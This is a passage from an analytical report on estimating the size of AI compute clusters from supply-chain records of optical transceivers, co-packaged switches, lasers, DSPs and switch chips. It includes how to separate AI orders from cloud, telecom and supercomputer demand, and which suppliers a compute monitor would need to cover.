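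Several other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Sugon, have large scale-up systems, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為昇騰950超節點首次真機亮相WAIC 384超節點已商用超750套* (2026). The article doesn't specify whether their links are optical, so a monitor can't assume that Huawei's ratio applies to them. Media OutReach's *Huawei Unveils the Industry's First NPO Optical Engine with Built-in Light Source* (2026) reports that more than 40 companies have backed a proposed standard for optical engines like Huawei's. This suggests wide interest in such links, but it is weak evidence that those companies will build them, because backing a standard takes little commitment.

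### A larger signal in records that are hard to get

A hidden CloudMatrix cluster should be easier to notice than an Nvidia cluster with the same computing power, because it uses more optical modules. To reach the 10²⁰ operations per second in the 2023 executive order, a builder would need about 333 CloudMatrix systems and 2.3 million 400G modules. An H100 cluster with the same computing power would need about 400,000 modules in a two-tier network or 600,000 in a three-tier one.

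But Huawei sells complete systems, so tracing transceiver orders would normally lead a monitor to Huawei, not to the cluster's owner. The orders would be more useful for estimating how many systems Huawei has built. If suppliers had shipped 8.3 million modules, enough for 1,200 CloudMatrix systems, and owners had declared only 1,000 systems, the monitor would have to account for the other 200, which could contain 76,800 chips. Some of the difference could be spare modules, replacements or unsold stock.

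This comparison requires the suppliers' shipment records, broken down by customer and preferably by product. Patel and colleagues count domestic production of networking equipment among China's strengths, so many of the modules may never cross a border and appear in customs data. If the Atlas 960E replaces the older systems, even the suppliers' records of finished modules will be less useful, because Huawei makes the optical engines itself.

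## Adjusting the count for linear-drive and co-packaged optics

Huawei's Atlas 960E has no plug-in transceivers in its scale-up network, and Nvidia now sells back-end switches without them. Both companies want to save the power that an ordinary transceiver uses to repair its electrical signal. Engineers can save this power in three ways, and each changes what a monitor can count.

### What each design removes

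In an ordinary switch, the signal travels 15 to 30 centimeters from the switch chip to the transceiver at the front of the box. It can lose 22 decibels on the way, according to Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency*, so less than 1% of its power arrives. The transceiver's digital signal processor (DSP) repairs the signal, which takes about half of the transceiver's power. The share is two thirds according to Nvidia's figures, reported by TechPowerUp (2025), but Nvidia has an incentive to give a high number because it sells co-packaged optics as a replacement.

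Linear-drive modules (LPO) have no DSP, so the switch chip drives the optical parts directly. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026) estimates that using them throughout the back-end network of a large GB300 cluster would cut transceiver power by 36%. Linear-drive modules fit the same slots as ordinary ones, so all the ratios in the previous sections still apply. But a monitor who estimates module numbers from DSP sales would miss them, including every module in Huawei's CloudMatrix. In January 2026 Patel and colleagues wrote that linear-drive modules were not yet widely used, so outside Huawei's systems this error is probably still small.

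Near-packaged optics (NPO) eliminate the plug-in module and move the optical engine, which converts between electrical signals and light, to a separate small board close to the chip. The engine sits in a socket, so a technician can still replace it. The Atlas 960E uses 5,500 of these engines in place of 48,000 modules. The engines carry 39,600 Tbit/s in total, close to the 38,400 Tbit/s the modules would have carried, so a monitor who knows the speed of the engines can still use the bandwidth formulas.

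Co-packaged optics (CPO) put the optical engine in the same package as the switch chip. The signal then loses only about 4 decibels, which leaves 40% of its power, and needs no DSP. The lasers are the parts most likely to fail, so they stay outside the package in modules that plug into the front of the switch. Fibers carry their light to the engines.

The buyer of a co-packaged switch orders no transceivers for it, but the servers still need them, at least for now. For example, Nvidia demonstrates its co-packaged InfiniBand switch with GB300 racks that connect through ordinary plug-in transceivers.

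### Inside one co-packaged switch

Nvidia's Quantum-X Photonics switch, the Q3450-LD, has 144 ports at 800 Gbit/s. Nvidia's specifications give it four switch chips. Each chip has six optical subassemblies with three engines apiece, so the switch has

4 × 6 × 3 = 72 engines of 1.6 Tbit/s.

The plug-in version of the same switch has 72 slots for 1.6T modules, according to Nvidia's user manual, so one engine replaces one module.

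Each laser module contains eight lasers and feeds 32 of the switch's 576 transmitting lanes, so each switch has 18 modules. Lambda, a cloud company that installed an early sample, also reports 18, or one for every eight ports, in *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us*.

Fiber counts provide another check. Optics & Photonics News' *NVIDIA Looks to Co-Packaged Optics for AI Factories* lists 288 data links and 36 laser inputs for each chip's package. Four packages therefore have 1,152 data links, or eight for each of the 144 ports, and 144 laser inputs, or one per laser.

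Nvidia's Ethernet line, Spectrum-X Photonics, has two models. The SN6810 has one switch chip, 128 ports at 800 Gbit/s, 32 engines of 3.2 Tbit/s and 16 laser modules. The SN6800 has four times as many of each. Both use the same laser module as the InfiniBand switch, also with one module for every eight ports. A monitor can therefore use one ratio for all three switches, but couldn't tell from an order for laser modules which switch the buyer has.

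Estimates based on laser chips need a different correction. Slides by Shainer (2025), who heads networking at Nvidia, show a 1.6T plug-in module using eight lasers and co-packaged optics using two for the same bandwidth. A monitor who assumed eight lasers per 1.6T when the switches used co-packaged optics would miss three quarters of the switch-end bandwidth.

### Recounting a cluster of 100,000 GPUs

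Take 100,000 GPUs with one 800 Gbit/s link each. A full three-tier network needs five switch ports per GPU, so with 144-port switches the builder needs

5 × 100,000 / 144 ≈ 3,470 switches.

Lambda's planning table for GB300 clusters follows the same rule. It has 1,440 co-packaged switches for 41,472 GPUs, exactly five ports per GPU.

With the larger Ethernet switch, which has 512 ports at the full 800 Gbit/s, two tiers are enough for this cluster.

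| What a monitor could count | Plug-in optics, three tiers (144 ports) | Quantum-X Photonics, three tiers (144 ports) | Spectrum-X Photonics SN6800, two tiers (512 ports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 3,470 | 3,470 | 590 |
| Switch-end 1.6T modules | 250,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Optical engines inside switches | 0 | 250,000 | 75,000 |
| Laser modules | 0 | 62,500 | 37,500 |
| Switch ports with a fiber connection | 500,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 |
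| Server-end 800G modules | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Laser modules can replace switch-end transceivers in the estimate. A full network with L tiers needs (2L−1)/8 of them per GPU, which is 0.625 for three tiers and 0.375 for two. If the monitor knows only that a buyer ordered 62,500 laser modules, the cluster could have 100,000 GPUs on three tiers or 167,000 on two. The monitor can narrow this down with the switch model, because 167,000 GPUs are too many for a single two-tier network even with 512-port switches.

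Co-packaged switches make server-end modules a better check on the GPU count. Every port on the Q3450-LD is a fiber connector, so each server link to it needs a module and cannot use copper. A builder could still avoid these modules by connecting servers to ordinary leaf switches with copper cables and buying co-packaged switches only for the upper tiers. The monitor also has to recognize the modules as server-end ones. Someone who mistook the 100,000 modules in the table for switch-end modules in a three-tier H100 network would divide by 2.5 and estimate only 40,000 GPUs.

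Unused ports cause a new error with co-packaged optics. A buyer of plug-in modules can leave those ports empty, but a co-packaged switch comes with engines for every port. If it also comes with all its laser modules, counting them will overstate the cluster by as much as counting switches does. Lambda's plan for 4,608 GPUs has 100 switches where the formula gives 96, an excess of only 4%, but in Cisco's design for the same number of GPUs the excess was about half.

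Published estimates of what these switches replace also need checking. Lambda writes that a data center with 128,000 GPUs would need roughly 655,000 transceivers in its switches. That is about five per GPU, apparently one for each switch port. With Nvidia's two-port modules, the number would be 320,000.

### How far buyers have adopted them

In April 2026, Cignal AI's market research report *CPO and ELSFP 1Q26 Update* still found no co-packaged products shipping in volume. Nvidia began supplying Spectrum-X Photonics switches to selected partners in June, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, TSMC start shipping next-gen CPO switches for AI data centers*. By late November, Nvidia said they were in full production and named CoreWeave, Lambda, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as first adopters. Broadcom's Bailly co-packaged switch was still shipping in small volumes in July, according to the research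 firm TrendForce in 鉅亨網's *TrendForce：輝達、博通CPO開始量產 三關鍵成瓶頸*.

Neither company appears to have published how many switches it has shipped. The largest known installation is Lambda's in Quebec, with more than 10,000 GPUs. Photonics Online's *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches*, a press release from November 2026, doesn't give a switch count, but Lambda's planning table implies about 216. With pluggable optics, those switches would have needed about 15,600 1.6T modules. Suppliers will ship more than 10 million such modules in 2026, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026), so the Quebec cluster reduced the year's total by less than 0.2%.

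Forecasts for 2030 are much higher. Cignal AI (2026) expects more than 30 million co-packaged ports a year by then, and expects the market for laser modules to grow from just over $100 million in 2026 to more than $1.5 billion. Much of this growth depends on scale-up networks, where the new optics would replace copper rather than transceivers. Cignal expects the first deployments there in late 2028 or early 2029.

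Patel and colleagues expect the largest cloud companies to adopt co-packaged optics slowly in back-end networks, because the savings are small. In a three-tier GB300 cluster, co-packaged switches lower the total cost by about 3% and power use by 2%. If the buyer can also drop a tier, the savings reach 7% and 4%. But the buyer loses the choice among many competing transceiver makers, and the switches are harder to repair. TrendForce says supply is tight, partly because makers of AI chips compete for the same packaging capacity. It expects large volumes in 2027 and 2028.

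### Reliability tests

A technician can replace a failed plug-in module in minutes, but a failed engine inside a switch package may put the entire switch out of use. Large buyers therefore wanted evidence of reliability before they ordered.

In the most useful published test, Meta ran 15 of Broadcom's Bailly switches, each with the equivalent of 128 ports at 400 Gbit/s, for about 11 months. According to Patel and colleagues, the ports averaged 2.6 million hours between failures over 15 million port-hours, compared with 0.5 to 1 million hours for ordinary modules. That implies only about six failures, so the true average could plausibly be between 1 and 7 million hours. The switches were also in a laboratory, where the temperature is steadier than in a working data center.

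Sources differ on the worst failures. Patel and colleagues cite a rate of 0.06% for failures that nobody could repair on site, each of which would disable 64 ports of 800 Gbit/s. Converge Digest quotes Meta's Drew Alduino as saying that the company had seen none after 15 million device-hours. Meta has since passed 50 million device-hours in a second phase. The co-packaged switches again appear more reliable in that phase, but Alduino cautions in a later Converge Digest report that the data are still changing.

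Nvidia claims 15 times the reliability of plug-in optics, while Meta's first results suggest three to five times. Lambda's own benchmarks in Quebec covered speed and temperature, and found up to 10% lower delays and a median optics temperature of 36°C, down from 51°C. Even Meta's smaller improvement would mean fewer replacement orders for a monitor to find.

### Fewer suppliers, but a broken time series

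Co-packaged switches concentrate the useful records in a few companies. TrendForce names only Nvidia and Broadcom as shipping them. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production with 4x Fewer Lasers* describes a production chain of five firms: TSMC makes the photonic chips, SPIL packages them, Lumentum makes the laser chips, TFC builds them into modules, and Foxconn assembles the switches. 聯合新聞網 counts eleven partners in all, including a second American laser maker, Coherent, and identifies TFC as a mainland Chinese company. Still, Nvidia's sales records alone would show who first bought each of its switches, whereas a buyer of plug-in modules can spread an order over many vendors.

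This helps only with builders who choose these switches. Plug-in optics remain the default, and Nvidia sells its switches in plug-in versions too. A government trying to hide a cluster could stay with ordinary modules. Its cost and power use would be a few percent higher, which seems a small sacrifice for avoiding a supplier that knows every customer.

Relying on a ratio from older data could cause a more serious error by concealing an undeclared cluster. Suppose owners have declared a million GPUs in three-tier networks, and a fifth of these use co-packaged switches without the monitor's knowledge. Using the old ratio, the monitor would expect 2.5 million switch-end modules, but the declared clusters would need only 2 million. A hidden cluster of 200,000 GPUs with ordinary optics would use the other 500,000, so the total would look normal. An agreement could prevent this by requiring owners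 to declare their switch models along with their accelerators.

Researchers can also correct the series by adding laser modules to it. Cignal AI now estimates co-packaged ports from laser-module shipments and expresses them as equivalent 1.6T and 3.2T plug-in ports. This should work reasonably well for back-end networks, as long as someone keeps counting both transceivers and laser modules.

Estimating the number of GPUs from laser modules will become harder once scale-up networks use the same modules. A Blackwell GPU has 7.2 Tbit/s of scale-up bandwidth, nine times its back-end bandwidth. If those links became optical at both ends, each GPU in a three-tier cluster would need about 2.9 laser modules instead of 0.625. A monitor who kept using the old ratio would overestimate the number of GPUs more than fourfold.

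## Separating AI networks from cloud, telecom and supercomputer demand

The estimates so far assumed that the equipment connects accelerators. But a monitor might see an order for tens of thousands of 800G transceivers and know nothing about the buyer's chips. The buyer could be building an AI cluster, an ordinary cloud data center, links between cities or a scientific supercomputer.

### Who buys 800G equipment

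Dell'Oro Group, a market research firm, classifies switches by their place in the data center. Its back-end category covers switches that connect servers with accelerators. In the second quarter of 2026, sales in this category exceeded front-end sales for the first time.

Most 800G switches went to back-end networks in mid-2025, while 100G, 200G and 400G made up more than two thirds of front-end sales, according to Dell'Oro figures reported by Converge Digest. Suppose that in 2026 nine tenths of back-end spending and a third of front-end spending went to switches of 800G or faster. Back-end networks would then account for about 73% of spending on those switches. If the front-end fraction had risen to half, the figure would be 64%. A monitor who knows only that an order is for switches this fast could therefore start by assuming about a 70% chance that it is for AI.

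Dell'Oro's back-end category covers more than training clusters. It also includes inference, according to Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*, and scale-up networks and links between AI sites, according to Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Switch Market Will Push Past $100 Billion by 2030* (2026). Ethernet switches for scale-up networks reached volume production in the third quarter of 2026, so part of the recent growth comes from links that used to be Nvidia's NVLink or another proprietary design.

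An order for 1.6T equipment is currently better evidence of AI than one for 800G. DIGITIMES's *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026) reports that suppliers shipped more than a million 1.6T ports for AI back-end networks in the third quarter of 2026. A Dell'Oro forecast in slides from Cisco (2026) predicts that most back-end ports will run at 1.6T in 2027. As cloud companies move their front-end networks to 800G, a monitor will have to raise the minimum port speed for flagging an order.

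Research firms define transceiver categories differently, so their figures don't combine well. LightCounting's category of optics for AI clusters covers Ethernet transceivers from 100G upward and co-packaged optics, in both scale-out and scale-up networks, according to Lightwave's *AI scale-up raises the stakes for transceivers and CPO adoption*. *Top Optical Transceiver Manufacturers in 2026*, a post on a transceiver vendor's blog, quotes the firm's estimate of $5 billion for this category in 2024. Another post on the same blog, *What is the optical transceiver market trend?*, gives LightCounting figures that imply about $10.6 billion for all Ethernet transceivers that year. AI clusters would then have accounted for just under half of spending across all speeds, and presumably a larger share at 800G.

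The vendor's blog also quotes a LightCounting forecast of $10 billion for AI clusters in 2026, while TrendForce's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026) forecasts $26 billion for AI transceivers. The lower figure is probably out of date. Cignal AI counted $7.7 billion of data-center optical components in the first quarter alone, though its datacom category doesn't separate AI from ordinary cloud use.

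The other categories in Cignal AI (2026) are telecom, industrial and consumer. The telecom figures include the coherent modules that cloud companies plug into routers to link their data centers, so they do not represent purchases by telephone companies alone. Cignal AI (2025) forecast just over 200,000 coherent 800G modules for 2026, which implies only roughly one for every 200 ordinary 800G modules.

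Telecom carriers are unlikely to order as many optical modules as a large cloud company might. In MarketBeat's *Cisco Systems Sees AI Fueling Optics Growth as Hyperscaler Demand Ramps Up*, Bill Gartner, who runs Cisco's optics business, contrasted selling a carrier a few thousand modules with selling a hypothetical cloud customer a million a month. Cloud companies are also driving growth in long-distance equipment. In the third quarter of 2026, suppliers' revenue from North American cloud companies rose 75%, while the whole market rose 24%, according to ServerNews' *Dell’Oro Group*.

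### Module types and server ports

The letters in a module's name indicate its reach.

| Type | Usual reach | Where buyers use it |
|---|---|---|
| SR (multimode) | 50–100 m | Within one hall |
| DR | 500 m | Across a building |
| FR | 2 km | Across a large building or campus |
| LR | 10 km | Between nearby buildings |
| ZR (coherent) | About 100 km | Between sites in one region |
| ZR+ (coherent) | Several hundred km or more | Between regions |

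Coherent modules encode data in the phase of the light as well as its brightness. This lets the signal travel much farther, but the module costs several times as much.

SR and DR modules rule out a long-distance telecom network, but they don't distinguish AI clusters from cloud data centers, because both need links of this length inside a building. Cignal AI reports that nearly all 1.6T modules are DR types.

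Coherent modules are no longer a fairly good sign that an order is not for a training cluster, because some AI clusters have outgrown the power supply of a single site. Cisco, Marvell and Google (with Virgo) are developing networks that join accelerators in different buildings or regions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. Cignal AI attributes a surge in 800ZR+ shipments to Meta's first large deployment of this kind. Gartner of Cisco, which sells this equipment, roughly estimates that connecting AI work across data centers takes about 15 times the capacity of traditional links between them. An unusually large coherent order may therefore point to AI.

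Server-end modules are more useful for identifying AI networks. In an ordinary cloud data center, a server usually has one or two ports at 25 to 200 Gbit/s and connects over copper to a switch in the same rack, so the buyer needs 800G optics only between switches. GPU servers usually have a fast port for each GPU, often with optics, so an order with one fast server-end port for every few switch-end modules is very probably for accelerators. A lack of server-end modules is much weaker evidence against accelerators, since the builder may have used copper.

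Fast ports don't always indicate accelerators. Sun (2026), in *optical_io*, estimates that a cloud data center with 73,728 servers and no GPUs would need 147,456 transceivers, assuming 800 Gbit/s per server. Few cloud servers need that much bandwidth today, but the estimate shows how large an order that isn't for AI training could become. An AI cluster can also have few ports relative to its accelerators, as in DeepSeek's A100 cluster, which has one port for every eight GPUs.

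### InfiniBand and Ethernet

InfiniBand was once a good marker of a large AI cluster, but that changed quickly, according to Dell'Oro's figures for switch sales in AI back-end networks.

| Period | InfiniBand | Ethernet |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Over 80% | Under 20% |
| 2025 | Under a third | Over two thirds |
| First quarter of 2026 | About a third | About two thirds |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Lower than in the first quarter | Higher than in the first quarter |

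The first row comes from ISE Magazine's *Ethernet is Winning the War Against InfiniBand in AI Back-End Networks* (2025) and the second from Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026). Monitoring only InfiniBand would have covered more than four fifths of the spending on these networks in late 2023 and about a third in early 2026. The largest builders account for much of the change, and insideHPC's *AI Back-End Networks Continue Shift to Ethernet* (2025) names Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI among the buyers behind Ethernet's growth.

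InfiniBand sales more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 as Nvidia shipped 800 Gbit/s switches with its Blackwell Ultra chips, according to Communications Today's *AI network ethernet switch sales more than double in Q1 2026*. The two main explanations for an order of fast InfiniBand switches are still an AI cluster and a supercomputer.

### Supercomputers

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve equations in 64-bit arithmetic. In June 2025, 271 of the 500 systems (54%) used InfiniBand, according to the InfiniBand Trade Association, an industry group. A year later, Nvidia claimed that its networking connected 376 systems, the vast majority over InfiniBand. If "the vast majority" means 80 to 90%, InfiniBand's share of the list was between 60% and 68%. The November 2026 list has only 27 new systems, according to TOP500 (2026), so that share can't have changed by more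 than about five percentage points since June.

The largest supercomputers use InfiniBand less often. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) reports that six of the top ten systems on the June list use Slingshot, HPE's network, and only two use InfiniBand. China's LineShine, which ranks first, uses its own network, LingQi. LineShine draws 42 megawatts, but a monitor would not find it in records of InfiniBand sales.

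A supercomputer needs a fast network for much the same reason as a training cluster. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks and gives each processor some of them. After every time step, the processors exchange the values at the edges of their blocks, and none can continue for long without its neighbors' results. Simulations of nuclear weapons also divide one large calculation among thousands of processors. A supercomputer's buyer therefore installs a back-end network, dense racks and a large power supply at one site.

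Many supercomputers also have the same chips as AI clusters. On the June list, 277 systems have accelerators, and 107 of those use Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The German climate computing center DKRZ has a machine with Nvidia GH200 chips and InfiniBand. Its core count corresponds to fewer than 200 accelerators, so few monitors would worry about it, but JUPITER, a German research system with the same design, has about 23,500. El Capitan, at the US weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, has about 45,000 AMD accelerators, nearly twice as many as Meta's 24,000-GPU cluster. A monitor also can't infer GPUs from an InfiniBand order, because some supercomputers use InfiniBand without GPUs. Tohoku University in Japan, for example, runs one with NEC's vector processors.

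Network speed helps a little to distinguish supercomputers from AI clusters. JUPITER has 200 Gbit/s per accelerator, half the per-accelerator speed of an ordinary H100 server, and El Capitan's Slingshot ports also run at 200 Gbit/s. An order for 800G modules would not be for Slingshot equipment of that generation, but it might be for JUPITER's InfiniBand network, because one 800G module in a switch can serve several slower ports.

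The choice of chip can be better evidence. Training uses low-precision arithmetic, while many physical simulations need 64-bit precision. TOP500 publishes results from its ordinary test and from a second one that allows lower precision for part of the work. SoftBank's machine, with Nvidia B200 chips, ran 24.4 times as fast in the second test as in the ordinary one. The speedup was 9.6 times for El Capitan, 7.9 for JUPITER and 3.6 for LineShine. A buyer who chooses chips with a very large speedup probably plans to use them for AI. A smaller speedup doesn't rule out training, because JUPITER's chips are closely related to the H100s in many AI clusters.

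Public laboratories usually announce their machines and submit them to the list, so a monitor can explain many of these orders. However, identifying a supercomputer only establishes why it was bought, and its owner may use it differently. El Capitan, for example, could train a large language model if its owner chose to.

### Two orders worth $48 million

In a hypothetical example, two orders are worth $48 million each, an ordinary 800G module costs $500, and a coherent one costs $5,000. Each order is about the size of a real one for 800G modules that a large cloud company placed with the manufacturer AOI in 2026, worth more than $53 million according to Converge Digest.

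| | Training cluster | Cloud region |
|---|---|---|
| 800G DR modules for switches | 80,000 | 76,000 |
| 800G modules for servers | 16,000 | 0 |
| 800G coherent modules | 0 | 2,000 |
| Network standard | Ethernet | Ethernet |
| Machines connected | 16,000 GB300 GPUs | 76,000 ordinary servers |
| Racks | 222 | About 2,100 |
| Power per rack | About 130 kW | About 18 kW |
| Total power | About 29 MW | About 38 MW |

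The training cluster has three tiers, with five switch-end modules and one server-end module per GPU. In the cloud region, each server has 200 Gbit/s and connects to its rack's switch over copper. Two levels of optical links run above that switch. Each server needs a quarter of an 800G link at each level, and each link has a module at both ends, so the total is one module per server. With oversubscription, the same modules could serve several times as many servers.

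The monitor starts with a 70% chance that each order is for AI and updates that estimate after every test. The first two percentages in each row are assumptions, except in the Ethernet row, which follows Dell'Oro's recent shares.

| Does the order include this? | AI orders that do | Cloud orders that do | Chance of AI, training order | Chance of AI, cloud order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server-end modules | 50% | 2% | 98% | 54% |
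| Coherent modules | 20% | 50% | 99% | 32% |
| Ethernet only | 67% | 100% | 98% | 24% |

The server-end modules nearly settle the first case. The second still has a 24% chance of being AI after all three tests, because many AI clusters could produce a similar order. These calculations treat the tests as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

Knowing what other equipment arrives at the site would resolve most of the remaining doubt. The cloud region needs about 2,100 racks of ordinary servers, most of which can be air-cooled. The training cluster fits into 222 racks, but each draws seven times as much power and needs liquid cooling. Total electricity use would not distinguish the two, since the cloud region uses somewhat more.

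A builder who wanted to hide the training cluster could connect the GPUs to their leaf switches with copper. The order would then have no server-end modules, and 96,000 switch-end modules would serve 24,000 GPUs. After the same three tests, the monitor would put the chance of AI at only 56%. If the builder also ordered some coherent modules as a decoy, the estimate would fall to 24%, the same as for the real cloud region. The monitor couldn't identify a cluster disguised this way from transceiver orders alone, but could still identify it from deliveries of GPU racks.

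### Buyers who build both

The hardest orders to classify come from the largest cloud companies, which build AI clusters and ordinary data centers at the same time. They can buy a single transceiver model in bulk and decide later which buildings to install the units in, so even a supplier's complete sales records would not show how many went to AI clusters.

AI is also changing what companies buy for front-end networks. Dell'Oro Group's *Agentic AI and Inference to Supercharge Front-End Networks Growth* (2026) predicts that inference and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) will make these networks grow faster. So even if a monitor correctly identifies an order as front-end equipment, the order could still be for an AI data center.

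The 70% starting estimate is too low for a buyer with no cloud business, public research program or carrier network, because the main innocent explanations don't apply. A government ministry or newly founded trading company that orders 96,000 fast modules would deserve an inquiry even before the monitor knew which modules were for servers.

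## Choosing which component to watch

Suppliers hold the purchase records that a monitor needs, but there are too many suppliers to cover. A module maker buys DSPs from one group of firms and lasers from another. The laser makers buy indium phosphide wafers, and the wafer makers buy indium. The further a firm is from the finished module, the less it knows about the data center where its product ends up.

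The number of parts also changes along the chain. The table shows what 100,000 H100s would need with three full tiers of 128-port switches and two-port server-end modules, assuming two to eight lasers per module. The wafer count is based on the assumptions that each laser takes up half a square millimeter and that half of the lasers work.

| Component | Per accelerator | For 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
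| Switch ASICs | 0.04 | 3,900 |
| Transceivers | 3 | 300,000 |
| DSPs | 3 (none with linear-drive modules) | 300,000 |
| Lasers | 6 to 24 | 600,000 to 2.4 million |
| 6-inch indium phosphide wafers | About 0.001 or less | 30 to 130 |

### Finished modules

Zhongji Innolight, a Chinese company, is the largest transceiver maker. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) puts its market share at 27%, while Cignal AI (2026) puts it at 34%. Estimates of Chinese makers' combined share range from 56% in TrendForce's *China Accounts for 56% of Global Optical Module Manufacturing* (2026) to two thirds from Counterpoint. These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

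| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Innolight, 27% | Counterpoint Research | Revenue from data-center transceivers, 2025 |
| Innolight, 34% | Cignal AI | Revenue from data-center optical components, first quarter of 2026 |
| Chinese makers, 56% | TrendForce | Contract manufacturing capacity, 2026 |
| Chinese makers, about 60% | Counterpoint Research, Cignal AI | Revenue |
| Chinese makers, nearly two thirds | Counterpoint Research | Number of modules |

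The two figures for Innolight differ mainly because the company grew so fast. Cignal AI put Innolight's revenue for all of 2025 at just over $5 billion out of $19 billion, or about 26%, which is close to Counterpoint's figure.

The 56% is a share of production capacity, not sales, although a headline in Tom's Hardware's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* presents it as a market share. It also seems to be based on who owns each factory rather than where it is, so it may include Innolight's factory in Thailand.

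If Chinese firms sell two thirds of the modules but earn 60% of the revenue, their average module costs about a quarter less than their competitors'. A monitor who converted revenue into modules at a single price would therefore undercount the Chinese modules.

Innolight and Eoptolink, another Chinese maker, had nearly half of all revenue in early 2026. If the American company Coherent kept the 17% share that Counterpoint gives it for 2025, the three largest firms had about 65%. But a builder trying to hide a cluster would buy from smaller firms. Makers shipped more than 42 million modules of 400G or faster in 2025, so the smaller firms probably sold around 14 million. The cluster in the example needs only 300,000.

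To close this gap, a monitor would need to cover a dozen or more firms, most of them Chinese. *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a ranking by the research firm LightCounting in which Chinese companies hold seven of the top ten places. The number of makers may also grow, because American companies are outsourcing production to Southeast Asia and TrendForce (2026) expects this to bring in new manufacturers.

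Module makers usually know their customers well. In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), Zhongji Innolight says it sells mostly without agents and manufactures mainly to order. Customers inspect its factories and certify each product before buying. Five customers account for 75% of its revenue, according to The Wire China (2026).

But the customer may be another equipment company. Cignal AI (2026) lists Nvidia among the leading suppliers of 800G modules, and Innolight and Eoptolink reportedly make most of those in Nvidia's clusters (Tom's Hardware, *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity*). When Innolight sells to Nvidia, or to a company like Cisco that may put its own label on the module, the monitor needs that buyer's records to find the data center.

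### Switches and switch ASICs

Nvidia makes both the chips and the finished switches for InfiniBand, so its records would cover nearly all new InfiniBand networks. Ethernet involves more companies. Broadcom has long dominated data-center switch chips, and Marvell is challenging it with its Teralynx line, according to Meishi Journal's *Marvell 技術全解析*. Nvidia and Cisco also design their own Ethernet chips. These four firms probably make most of the fast switch chips used outside China, though recent market shares are hard to find.

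A monitor would have few switch ASICs to count. The example cluster needs one for every 26 GPUs, and would need fewer with newer chips. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 can serve 256 ports at 400 Gbit/s, so a full three-tier network for 100,000 GPUs would take about 2,000 chips. But 400 of these chips missing from the records could connect 20,000 GPUs.

Broadcom sells its chips to switch companies such as Arista and to contract manufacturers such as Celestica and Accton, which build switches for large cloud companies. Broadcom probably knows those cloud companies, because they choose the chip, but it is less likely to know a small buyer who orders finished switches from a vendor. The vendor would know that buyer and may stay in touch, since switches need software updates and repairs. A secretive buyer could buy through a reseller and do without support.

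Builders can't replace the ASIC inside a switch, but they can choose a different switch. Some avoid the four suppliers altogether, as Google does inside its TPU pods and Huawei in CloudMatrix.

### Digital signal processors

An ordinary module usually contains one DSP, so a count of DSPs is nearly a count of modules. Far fewer companies supply DSPs than modules. Counterpoint describes Broadcom and Marvell as a duopoly that supplies Innolight and Eoptolink, and Innolight confirms that its signal chips for 200G and faster come mainly from outside China. *The Quiet Architect*, an investment newsletter by bepresearch, reports that Marvell has about 70% of the market. The newsletter is a weak source, but the exact split matters little to a monitor who has both companies' records.

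These records would cover the newest equipment too. Marvell (2026) reports that its Ara DSP for 1.6T modules is shipping in high volume. A monitor could use the DSP model to distinguish 1.6T modules from 800G ones, but not to determine whether a module plugs into a switch or a server.

The duopoly may not last. MaxLinear sells a competing chip with eight lanes of 200 Gbit/s, enough for a 1.6T module, according to Lightwave's *MaxLinear*. Nvidia is reportedly developing its own 1.6T DSPs and expects them to meet about half of its needs, according to Burke (2026), *Broadcom's DSP Launch Intensifies the AI Optics Race with Marvell*. The monitor would then have to cover four firms, still far fewer than the number of module makers.

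DSP makers rarely know the end user. Marvell knows how many chips it sold to Innolight but usually has no reason to learn where the modules went. Large advance orders also make it uncertain when chips will arrive. I-Connect007 reported in August 2026 that the module maker Crealights had secured 10 million DSPs, equal to nearly a quarter of the number of modules of 400G or faster that all makers shipped in 2025. Deliveries could take years, so a monitor should count such chips when they arrive.

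A module maker can't easily change DSPs, because customers take a long time to approve a redesigned module. A cluster builder can avoid DSPs more easily by choosing linear-drive modules or co-packaged optics.

### Lasers

An advantage of watching lasers is that the newer co-packaged switches still need them. Like plug-in modules, these switches get their light from indium phosphide lasers, as LEDinside's *InP Shortage Emerges as AI Optical Interconnect Bottleneck* (2026) explains.

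Suppliers sell two main kinds of laser for optical modules. An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) combines a laser and a very fast shutter on one chip, and a module usually has one for each lane, or eight in an 800G module. A continuous-wave (CW) laser emits a steady beam. In a silicon photonics module, a separate chip splits that beam among several lanes and adds the data, so the module needs only a few lasers.

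TrendForce's *AI Data Center Expansion to Drive Combined Monthly Capacity* (2026) gives Lumentum, Broadcom and Mitsubishi Electric about 72% of the market for EMLs. For CW lasers, Broadcom, Sumitomo Electric, Coherent, and the Taiwanese makers LandMark and LuxNet have about 74% of capacity. A monitor would need records from these seven firms to cover roughly three quarters of each kind of laser. Chinese companies account for a growing part of the rest. TrendForce expects their share of laser capacity to rise from 16% in 2025 to 28% in 2028.

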